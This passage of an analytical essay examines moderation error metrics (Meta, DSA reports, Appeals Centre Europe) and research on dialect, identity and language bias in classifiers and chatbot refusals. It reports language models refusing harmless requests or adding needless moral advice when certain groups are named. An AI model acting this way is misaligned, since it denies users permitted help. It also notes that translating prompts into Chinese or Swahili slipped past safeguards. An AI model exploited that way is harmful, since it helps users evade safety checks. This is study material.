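Worldwide precision may have improved only modestly over these 18 months, which seems hard to reconcile with a 75% fall in mistakes. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision between 80% and 90%, and the later figures range from 87% to 92%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the early estimate left out spam attacks while the later ones cover "the majority" of enforcement.

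### How mistakes fall faster than precision rises

Part of the answer is that the 75% applies only to the United States, where Meta has not published precision. But the two results could both be true of the same country, because

number of mistakes = number of removals × (1 − precision)

A platform can therefore cut its mistakes just by removing less. The figures below are invented.

| | Removals | Precision | Mistakes | Correct removals |
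|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 85% | 15 million | 85 million |
| After, far fewer removals | 37.5 million | 90% | 3.75 million | 33.75 million |
| After, half as many removals | 50 million | 92.5% | 3.75 million | 46.25 million |

Mistakes fall by 75% in both "after" rows. In the middle row, precision rises by only five points, and most of the drop in mistakes comes from removing less content. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50% in early 2025. If removals in the United States fell by no more than that, the share of removals that were wrong must have halved as well, as in the bottom row. Meta most likely both removed less and chose its removals better.

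In the bottom row, the platform makes 11 million fewer wrongful removals but also 39 million fewer correct ones, so it gives up about 3.5 correct removals for each wrongful one it avoids. That trade reduces total harm only if a wrongful removal does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a miss, which is plausible for mild insults but not for threats.

Switching off the least precise classifiers loses fewer correct removals per mistake avoided than raising every threshold. Turning off a classifier with 40% precision, for example, avoids six mistakes for every four correct removals lost. Meta did both and has not said how much each contributed to reducing mistakes.

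### What happened to the harmful posts

Meta's main measure of what its moderation misses is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to violating content. After January 2025, prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
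| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share of views that were of violent content roughly tripled, from about one in 1,500 to one in 500. Because the labelling changed during that period, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the rise was real. The best evidence that reducing mistaken enforcement let more violent content through is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed the increase to its own changes and said it had since taken steps to limit it. The share fell at the end of that year after Meta adjusted its detection technology, which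 also suggests that enforcement settings affect how much violent content people see.

Social Media Today objected that Meta was choosing to let through material its systems could have removed, and was presenting this as a benefit. The prevalence of most other violations stayed flat, however, which suggests that the posts Meta now leaves up are mostly harmless or that few people see them. This counts somewhat against the criticism.

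But prevalence doesn't show what share of harmful content Meta now misses. Suppose users post 1,000 violating items in one month and the platform removes 800. The next month they post 500 and it removes 300. In both months 200 items remain, and if people view them equally often, prevalence stays the same even though recall, the share of violating items removed, has dropped from 80% to 60%.

Prevalence also gives more weight to posts that many people see. This makes sense for violent videos, since a copy nobody watches does little harm, but less sense for bullying, where a cruel message may do serious damage even if only one person reads it.

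In some areas both kinds of error seem to have fallen. Meta says that newer AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The share of Facebook views that were of nudity and sexual activity also fell, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, while overall precision stayed at around 91%. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

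This last result may be unreliable. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models both remove nudity and count what remains, any nudity that both miss will lower the measured figure just as removing it would. Having people label a random part of the sample would show whether this is happening.

### What European law makes platforms report

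The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation. For years, platforms could define accuracy themselves. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for late 2023 defined it as the share of enforcement decisions that were "upheld or maintained", and reported 98.6%. This measure is flattering if it counts uncontested removals as maintained. Under that definition, YouTube would also have scored 98.6% in the spring of 2020, when half of all appeals succeeded.

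Davy argued that the Act required platforms to report the wrong things, mostly counts of removals and appeals, and that the accuracy indicators published up to then were essentially meaningless. The Act did not require platforms to publish precision or recall.

A newer rule partly answers this criticism. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard template that asks for accuracy, precision and recall for automated removals. It also requires a measure of how much users are exposed to illegal or forbidden content. The largest platforms first had to use the template for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, collected the results for eight social media platforms, including these five:

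| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy of 100% and recall of 52% can both be correct, because accuracy is a very poor measure of a filter's performance when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, a filter with Facebook's precision and recall would remove 520 of them along with about 22 harmless posts, and would miss the other 480. That is about 500 errors in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

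The recall column is harder to interpret. A recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube's automated systems miss nearly every violation, which is hard to believe of a company that relies on them so heavily. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is also questionable, because it exactly matches the share of all violating content that TikTok said its automated systems acted on without human review, as reported by Social Media Today. TikTok can count only the violations it has found, so if the two figures are the same measurement, its recall is the share of known violating content that software dealt with and excludes videos that nobody caught.

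The arithmetic also supports this. If TikTok calculated all three of its figures on the same set of items, about 96% of those items must have broken the rules. That can't be true of TikTok videos in general, but it could be true of videos that someone had already flagged. The same calculation for YouTube gives about 1%. The template has standardised the names of the measures, but each company still seems to choose its own denominator.

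Meta's own figures also differ from one another. Its European reports for late 2025 put precision at 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram, well above the lower limits of 90% and 87% it announced worldwide for the third quarter. The European figures cover only automated removals, while the worldwide ones include decisions by human reviewers. Software may be more precise than people, perhaps because it handles the easier cases, or Meta may do better in Europe than elsewhere. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

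Trujillo and colleagues found more basic problems as well. Platforms must also file a record of each moderation decision in a public EU database, and the totals should match those in their reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held records of about 170,000. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down their accuracy figures by country, although the rules require a breakdown by language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

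### Decisions reversed, and decisions to leave content up

Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That was 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Like YouTube's reinstatements in 2020, the total gives a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, and the 30% is weak evidence of the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal, so governments did not directly cause most of these removals.

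Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute settlements* describes one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. Appeals Centre staff judge each post by the platform's own policies, including exceptions based on human rights. This removes one weakness of Meta's precision metric, because someone other than Meta decides whether the removal was correct.

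Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Centre could examine the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default. These defaults don't show whether the platform's decision was right, and counting them as errors would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

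Unlike most records of appeals, the Centre's figures include complaints about posts that platforms refused to remove.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
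| All policies | 52% | 63% |

Platforms wrongly removed some posts as hate speech and wrongly left up many others that users had reported. No change of threshold would fix both problems. But for restricted goods, which include drugs and firearms, all the errors the Centre found were wrongful removals. We would expect this if the threshold were simply too strict, though 19 cases are too few to be sure.

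People choose which decisions to dispute, so these percentages don't describe moderation as a whole. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, and groups that know the rules well tend to pick strong cases. This selection also explains how the Centre could overturn 55% of the Facebook removals it examined when Meta puts its overall error rate at about 10%.

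The Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's disputed decisions to leave reported hate speech online, during a year that overlaps with the period for which TikTok reported 97.6% precision. Both figures can be correct because precision covers only the content a platform removes, so the 97.6% doesn't reflect hate speech that TikTok wrongly left online.

The Centre's decisions are not binding. In the three groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

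### What AI developers publish

AI developers seldom publish precision. Most of their figures are shares of traffic or of test requests. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card is an exception, and reports precision of 37% and 24% on deliberately difficult tests.

Anthropic's 2025 paper, Constitutional Classifiers, reported a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals. Its 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, reduced the computation the filters need and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one in 2,000. Both figures include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. They cover only filters for a narrow range of dangerous subjects and exclude anything the model itself declines.

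System cards often also report the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. In Anthropic's cards, this share has generally been below 1%. The company selects the requests and decides that they are harmless, so the developer is judging itself, as with Meta's precision. The result also depends on how difficult the requests are. A model might answer every ordinary question in the set and still refuse many of the chemistry questions that a professional would ask.

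The table sets these figures beside those of the platforms.

| Figure | Value | Share of what | Includes correct blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, mid-2026 | about 8–9% | Removals | No |
| Meta, late 2025 | under 0.1% | Everything posted | No |
| TikTok, late 2025 | 2.4% | Automated removals | No |
| EU reversals | 30% | Appealed decisions | No |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Sampled conversations | Yes |
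| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% | Production traffic | Yes |
| Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | Sessions | Yes |

The fairest comparison is between Meta's 0.1% and the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, since both are shares of everything each system handles. Even if every block was a mistake, the filter wrongly stopped only about one harmless request in 2,000. By this measure it does about as well as Meta or better, though Meta enforces rules on dozens of subjects and the filter covers very few. The broader safeguards on Fable 5 triggered far more often.

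The same filter could have much lower precision than Meta's moderation. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, 1 in 10,000 was dangerous, or 1,000 in total. A filter that blocks 0.05% of that traffic stops 5,000 requests, so its precision is at most 20%, compared with about 91% on Facebook. The real share of dangerous requests isn't public, so the filter's actual precision could be higher or lower.

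No rule seems to require AI developers to publish their error counts. The reporting duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online intermediaries and were written for services that moderate what their users post, so they fit a chatbot's refusal to answer a question poorly. Developers publish their figures voluntarily and choose the denominators.

Europe's experience with platforms suggests that requiring AI developers to report precision and recall would achieve little unless the rule also specified which requests to count. Precision would be easier to define than recall. A developer could take a random sample of a few thousand blocked requests on each subject and have people outside the company label them. The main obstacle is privacy. Appeals Centre Europe can often look at a disputed post because it is still online, but almost nobody outside an AI company can see the conversations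 its filters blocked.

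## Tests of unequal errors across dialects, identities and languages

Meta's precision figures and Anthropic's refusal rates are averages over all users. If a filter blocks one group's harmless posts five times as often as everyone else's, the average can hide the difference. Researchers test for such gaps by collecting harmless texts that differ in dialect or in the speaker's identity, running them through the same classifier and comparing false positive rates.

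### How one threshold treats two groups differently

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts. Of these, 1,000 are in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak, and 9,000 are in mainstream English. In each group 5% of posts break the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of those. But it gives somewhat higher scores to harmless posts in African American English, so a single threshold removes 10% of them, compared with 2% of the harmless posts in mainstream English. (The numbers are invented.)

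| | Mainstream English | African American English | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 171 | 95 | 266 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Precision | 70% | 32% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 90% | 96.8% |

People who wrote a tenth of the posts suffered more than a third of the wrongful removals. A company that looked only at the last column would miss this, because that column shows 96.8% accuracy and a low false positive rate.

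### The 2019 studies of African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger gap in real data, using two public collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first had about 25,000 tweets, each marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second had about 100,000, each marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to call it offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35).

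The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its false positives on tweets it had not seen.

| Training data | Category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Second collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

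The first classifier flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. Its overall accuracy was still 91.4%, and it was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). The labellers had marked 77% of all the tweets as offensive, and an even larger share of those in African American English, so a classifier could flag almost everything in that dialect and still match most of the labels.

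The table shows large gaps only in the "offensive" and "abusive" categories. Error rates for hate speech were low, and in the first collection they were higher for white-aligned tweets.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for abuse. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. In another, from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by Black authors as offensive. The researchers acknowledge that treating these gaps as errors assumes the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

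Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. They compared the classifiers' results on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language typical of Black users and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language typical of white users. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's. Another labelled 17.8% of the first group's tweets and 8.0% of the second's as abusive. The main exception was a classifier that labelled a slightly smaller share of the first group's tweets as racist, but it applied that label to well under 1% of either group's tweets.

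A few words could account for part of the gap. The form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use among themselves, appeared fifteen times as often in the first group's tweets. The researchers therefore repeated the test on only the tweets that contained this word, and most gaps shrank while a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one classifier still labelled 7.4% of the first group's tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the second's. Differences in vocabulary explain much of the disparity, but probably not all of it.

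The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two collections of labelled tweets and a method of guessing dialect. Both used a model that had learned which words are common in tweets from neighbourhoods with many Black or white residents. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognising dialect from text "tricky and contended". If the model identifies a dialect partly by words that labellers also treat as abusive, the method will exaggerate the gap. The comparison by stated race avoids this problem, and its gap was smaller. The smaller gap is consistent with some exaggeration, but including Black authors who don't write in African American English would also narrow it.

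### How the error gets into the model

The studies suggest the following sequence.

1. Researchers gather training data by searching for words on lists of hateful terms. Some of those words are common in African American English, so the sample contains an unusual amount of it.
2. Annotators see each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and label some friendly or ordinary remarks as offensive.
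3. A classifier trained on the labels finds that words typical of the dialect predict "offensive", and gives them weight.
4. When someone later uses those words in a harmless post, the score is too high.

Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity. Sap and colleagues found that it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of African American English would understand both as harmless.

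"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) reports an experiment in which three groups of workers labelled 1,351 tweets. The first group got no extra information, the second was told what dialect each tweet seemed to be in, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of answers saying that a tweet could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. So a sizeable part of the labels depended on whether workers were prompted to think about the author's dialect or race. The experiment can't show which labels were right, because some workers may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

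*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The annotators' own race made no difference to these ratings, which suggests that hiring a more diverse group would not be enough. Expertise did not solve the problem either. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the collections that Davidson and colleagues used, but the classifier trained on it still flagged the first group's tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

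Biased labels also make the error harder to measure. When annotators wrongly label a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agrees, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct. The 46.3% covers only tweets that annotators had labeled inoffensive, so the classifier would probably flag a higher share of all harmless tweets.

### Attempts to remove the bias

The labelling experiment suggests telling annotators about dialect before they label anything. Another remedy is to change how the classifier learns. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which a second model predicts the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a text, and the classifier is trained to detect abuse while making that prediction fail. The paper reports substantially fewer false positives on African American English and little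 loss in detecting hate speech. This is encouraging, but if the labels used to measure detection carry the same bias, the real loss may be larger or smaller than reported.

A platform could also set a separate threshold for each dialect. In the invented example, raising the threshold for African American English until its false positive rate fell to 2% would spare 76 harmless posts. It would probably also let through more abuse within that community, a trade-off that Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn about in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The platform would also have to guess every user's dialect, which often amounts to guessing their race. Research on remedies also depends on uncertain guesses about dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, estimated dialect with the same word-based model.

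*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that try to remove toxicity from a model after training as often brittle. Commercial products still made the errors in 2024, regardless of any success in the laboratory.

### Identity words and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers also misjudge mainstream English texts that mention a group. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because "gay" was often used as an insult in its training data. Researchers can test for this by changing only one word in a sentence.

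In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that websites can use to screen posts, sending more than five million queries in 2024. The table shows results on two collections of texts, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hate speech is mostly explicit in one collection and avoids slurs in the other.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hateful texts missed |
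|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

All five services flagged many harmless texts in the explicit collection and missed many hateful ones in the implicit collection, as we would expect if they relied heavily on particular words. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

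Replacing a majority group's name with a minority group's usually raised the scores of harmless sentences. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people, especially with the word "gay", and slight or reversed for Asian and Latino people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

Hartmann and colleagues also examined 928 false positives by hand. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's errors, while neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 6% to 27%. These shares depend on what the test collections contained, but they suggest that a study of dialect alone would miss many of the unequal errors.

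Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves, are harder still. Sabadin and colleagues describe results from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. Four systems cleared only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". They almost always cleared harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Their training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing but far fewer friendly uses of slurs.

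Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored higher for toxicity than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which the study describes as a way of preparing one another for hostility, while white nationalists can write politely. The comparison shows that toxicity scores don't measure harm, but it gives no false positive rate, because the scores are averages over accounts rather than decisions about individual tweets.

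### What laboratory tests miss about live removals

None of these studies counted posts that a platform had removed. Sap et al. and Davidson et al. built their own classifiers from public data, and a platform's classifier may be better or worse. The widest gaps were also in the "offensive" category, but platforms tend to ban hate speech and harassment rather than everything that someone might find offensive.

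Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often ranked texts more accurately than their yes-or-no decisions suggested, so some errors came from poorly chosen thresholds. A website can set its own threshold and send doubtful posts to a human reviewer, and Jigsaw advises against full automation. Human review could correct much of the bias if the reviewer knows the dialect, but a reviewer who misreads it would confirm the classifier's mistakes.

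Measuring the real disparity would require a random sample of a platform's removals, labelled by people familiar with each dialect, and an estimate of how many harmless posts each group wrote. Only the platforms hold these data, though surveys of people whose posts were removed give some evidence of who is affected.

Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to examine its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) found that Meta over-enforced Arabic content more than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it detected more Arabic posts automatically and missed more violations in Hebrew. Because BSR had access to internal data, its review is stronger evidence about live removals than any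 test of a public classifier. The other causes BSR gave included legal rules on designated terrorist organisations and poor routing of posts in Arabic dialects to reviewers who understood them. BSR also thought that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because their training data repeated human reviewers' mistakes, much as the tweet classifiers picked up annotators' errors.

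Comparing only false positives, or only wrongful refusals, can make a system look good in a language it doesn't understand. A keyword filter with no words in a language will never wrongly flag a post in that language, but it will also never catch any abuse. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful texts from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

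### Refusals that depend on who the user is

With a language model, researchers can keep a request the same and change what the user reveals about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) did this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, using GPT-3.5, which was then the free version of ChatGPT. They sent more than 225,000 sensitive requests, each preceded by a short invented introduction, and found that the clearest effect concerned politics.

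| Request | Refusals to conservative users | Refusals to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| To support a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| To support a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused more often when a request clashed with the user's stated politics. It also seemed to guess users' politics from other details, such as the American football team they supported. It refused fans of teams with conservative supporters much as it refused conservatives, and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often on every type of request.

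The results for demographic groups are less secure. Asian-American personas were refused most often, and female personas were refused more often than male ones when they asked for restricted information. But each group had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT. Refusals of restricted information also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same race, so some of the apparent effect of race or gender on these requests may come from incidental details in the introductions. Many of the requests, such as how to cheat on a test, were also ones a developer might reasonably want refused.

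Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested stated identity and dialect separately. They asked two small open models to complete about 2,200 sentence fragments from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others included no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, while Google's Gemma-3-12B often failed to complete the sentence.

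| How the prompt began | Soft refusals by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Standard English, "I'm Black" | 28.6% |
| Standard English, "I'm White" | 20.0% |
| African American English, no biography | 5.3% |
| Singlish, no biography | 0.7% |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.3% |

Haq and Saldías found that prompts in African American English drew far fewer refusals than prompts with a biography, but slightly more than standard English prompts without one. Dialect itself made little difference, and most of the gap came from the biography, since even "I'm White" raised soft refusals from 4.3% to 20.0%. These results support their conclusion that announcing membership in a group sets off safety filters, but not their claim that sounding like a member works as a "dialect jailbreak".

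Comparing the Black and white biographies is the fairest test of identity because they differ by only one word, and the gap between them was 8.6 points. But only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the soft refusals included replies such as "provide the full prompt". Gemma may have treated the biography as the start of a conversation and failed to interpret the fragment that followed. Black users got worse service in this test, but a safety filter was probably not the main reason.

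### Direct tests of dialect

Few published studies compare refusals of the same requests in two dialects, and those from 2025 and 2026 cover small or older models. One is the test by Haq and Saldías, and another is *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which models judged positive and negative traits from tweets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. When given both versions together, it refused 11% of each. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever refused.

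Further training intended to make Llama treat the dialects alike cut its refusal rate to 5.5% for African American English and 2.9% for standard English, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about 1.1 to 1.9. Whether the training helped depends on whether fairness is measured by the difference or the ratio. It is also debatable whether refusing to judge someone's character from a tweet is over-refusal.

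Mire and colleagues looked for bias at an earlier stage, in the reward models that developers often use to train language models. A reward model scores answers according to what human annotators preferred. If it scores text in a dialect less accurately, the language model could learn to answer that dialect's speakers badly. The researchers machine-translated about 1,800 test cases into African American English and gave both versions to 17 reward models. On the translated versions, the models were on average four percentage points less accurate at picking the answer that people preferred, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

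That drop can lead to too much refusal or too little. For a mainstream English prompt requesting a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score. For the translated prompt, it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. A language model trained on such scores would refuse too little.

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream versions of answers higher than the machine-translated ones, but only six did so on pairs where people had written both versions. The translations may have sounded unnatural, and the reward models may have penalised that rather than the dialect. Haq and Saldías's results are open to similar doubts because they used one artificial line of African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") for every prompt.

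### Refusals that depend on the group discussed

There is stronger evidence that naming certain groups changes whether a model answers. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a harmless task that moderators or researchers might need. The models refused or added needless moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

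The researchers divided each group's share of false refusals by its share of all posts to see which groups were affected. If posts about nationality made up 10% of all posts and 16% of false refusals, the ratio would be 1.6.

| Target of the hateful post | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability | 0.99 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

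The ratios for race and sexual orientation fell between 1.16 and 1.30. Some of the differences between groups could come from the content of the posts, because the models also refused more often when a post was more toxic, and the ratios don't adjust for toxicity. If attacks on nationality were harsher than attacks on women, the ratios would differ even if the models treated the groups alike. Swear words mattered less. In one collection, only about a fifth of the posts that models wrongly refused to rewrite contained any.

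In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked models to finish sentences without hateful content, such as "A [group member] is known for...", and changed only the group. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 English prompts, or 3.4%. It refused 17.8% of those about a "Black person", 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none.

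Zhang and colleagues call all 169 refusals false because the sentences are neutral. That is slightly too strong, since "A Black person tends to..." invites a stereotype, and more than 40% of GPT-5.2's English completions contained one. But a model could also finish the sentence harmlessly, and a developer trying to avoid stereotypes would have reason to do so for every group.

### Refusals that depend on the language

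When the researchers machine-translated the same 4,900 prompts into Swahili, GPT-5.2's refusals fell from 169 to zero. Its safeguard seems to have depended on English wording rather than on the meaning of the request. But the share of GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity that contained a stereotype rose from 39% to 51%. Native speakers also found systematic errors in the translations, which may explain some of the difference.

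Im and colleagues also found large differences across languages. Gemma-2-9B refused to rewrite more than 40% of hateful posts in Spanish, while GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% in Chinese. These rates are hard to compare because the posts differed between languages. A second test is more informative because it started from one set of English posts. When the researchers translated the posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and translated the results back, false refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. They suspect that the model is less sensitive to hateful content in Chinese. If so, translating the posts would also help someone get a harmful request past the safeguard.

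Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, ran the largest comparison. They sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models through internet connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They counted a reply as soft moderation if it was evasive, changed the subject, lectured the user or gave false information. Soft moderation occurred in 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% of those in Zulu.

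The Swahili and Zulu studies measured different things, which may explain why the African language fared worse only in the Zulu study. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, while Lipphardt and colleagues' figure includes vague and false answers, which a model with a weak grasp of Zulu might give even when no safeguard is involved. Gemini's Swahili completions were also blander than its English ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to weaker command of the language. Together, the studies suggest that speakers of less common languages may meet fewer outright refusals and still get fewer useful answers.

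Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated replies to the same German political statements about 74% more often for connections from India than from Brazil. Differences between models could be much larger. The online version of DeepSeek moderated the Chinese queries about religion almost twenty times as often as GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers chose queries likely to trigger moderation, some of them plainly harmful, so these rates are not false refusal rates.

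### Whether the mechanism carries over

Language models repeat part of the pattern found in moderation. Commercial moderation services flagged neutral sentences for containing terms such as "gay", and GPT-5.2 refused neutral sentences for containing terms such as "Black person". In both cases the system had probably learned to associate a term with harm, which is the third step of the mechanism described above.

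The earlier steps carry over less well. Annotators of moderation datasets judged whether someone else's post was offensive, often after a keyword search had filled the sample with African American English. Labels for refusal training record whether a model should answer a request, or which of two answers is better. Anthropic trained its revised biology classifier on data generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden subjects. Labelling such data doesn't require judging whether a tweet in an unfamiliar dialect is rude.

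A model could still penalise a dialect because its training data contained little of it. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. A model trained on so little of a dialect may misunderstand it, which can lead it either to refuse needlessly or, as with the iPhone PIN, to answer when it should have refused. Mislabelled tweets, by contrast, lead mainly to over-enforcement.

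The direct tests fit this more modest expectation. The gaps between dialects were about one point for Gemma and three for Llama before its extra training, far below the 37-point gap that Sap and colleagues measured. We should therefore expect refusals to depend on identity words, but the moderation studies are not good reason to expect a large penalty for dialect. A large penalty is most likely in requests about violence, drugs or sex, where slang often resembles the language of real threats or crimes.

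In a better test, speakers of African American English would write harmless requests on those subjects in their own words, both in the dialect and in mainstream English, and researchers would send them to current models. If a model refused 1% of the requests in one dialect and 2% in the other, researchers would need about 2,300 requests in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

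## Benchmarks of over-refusal in language models

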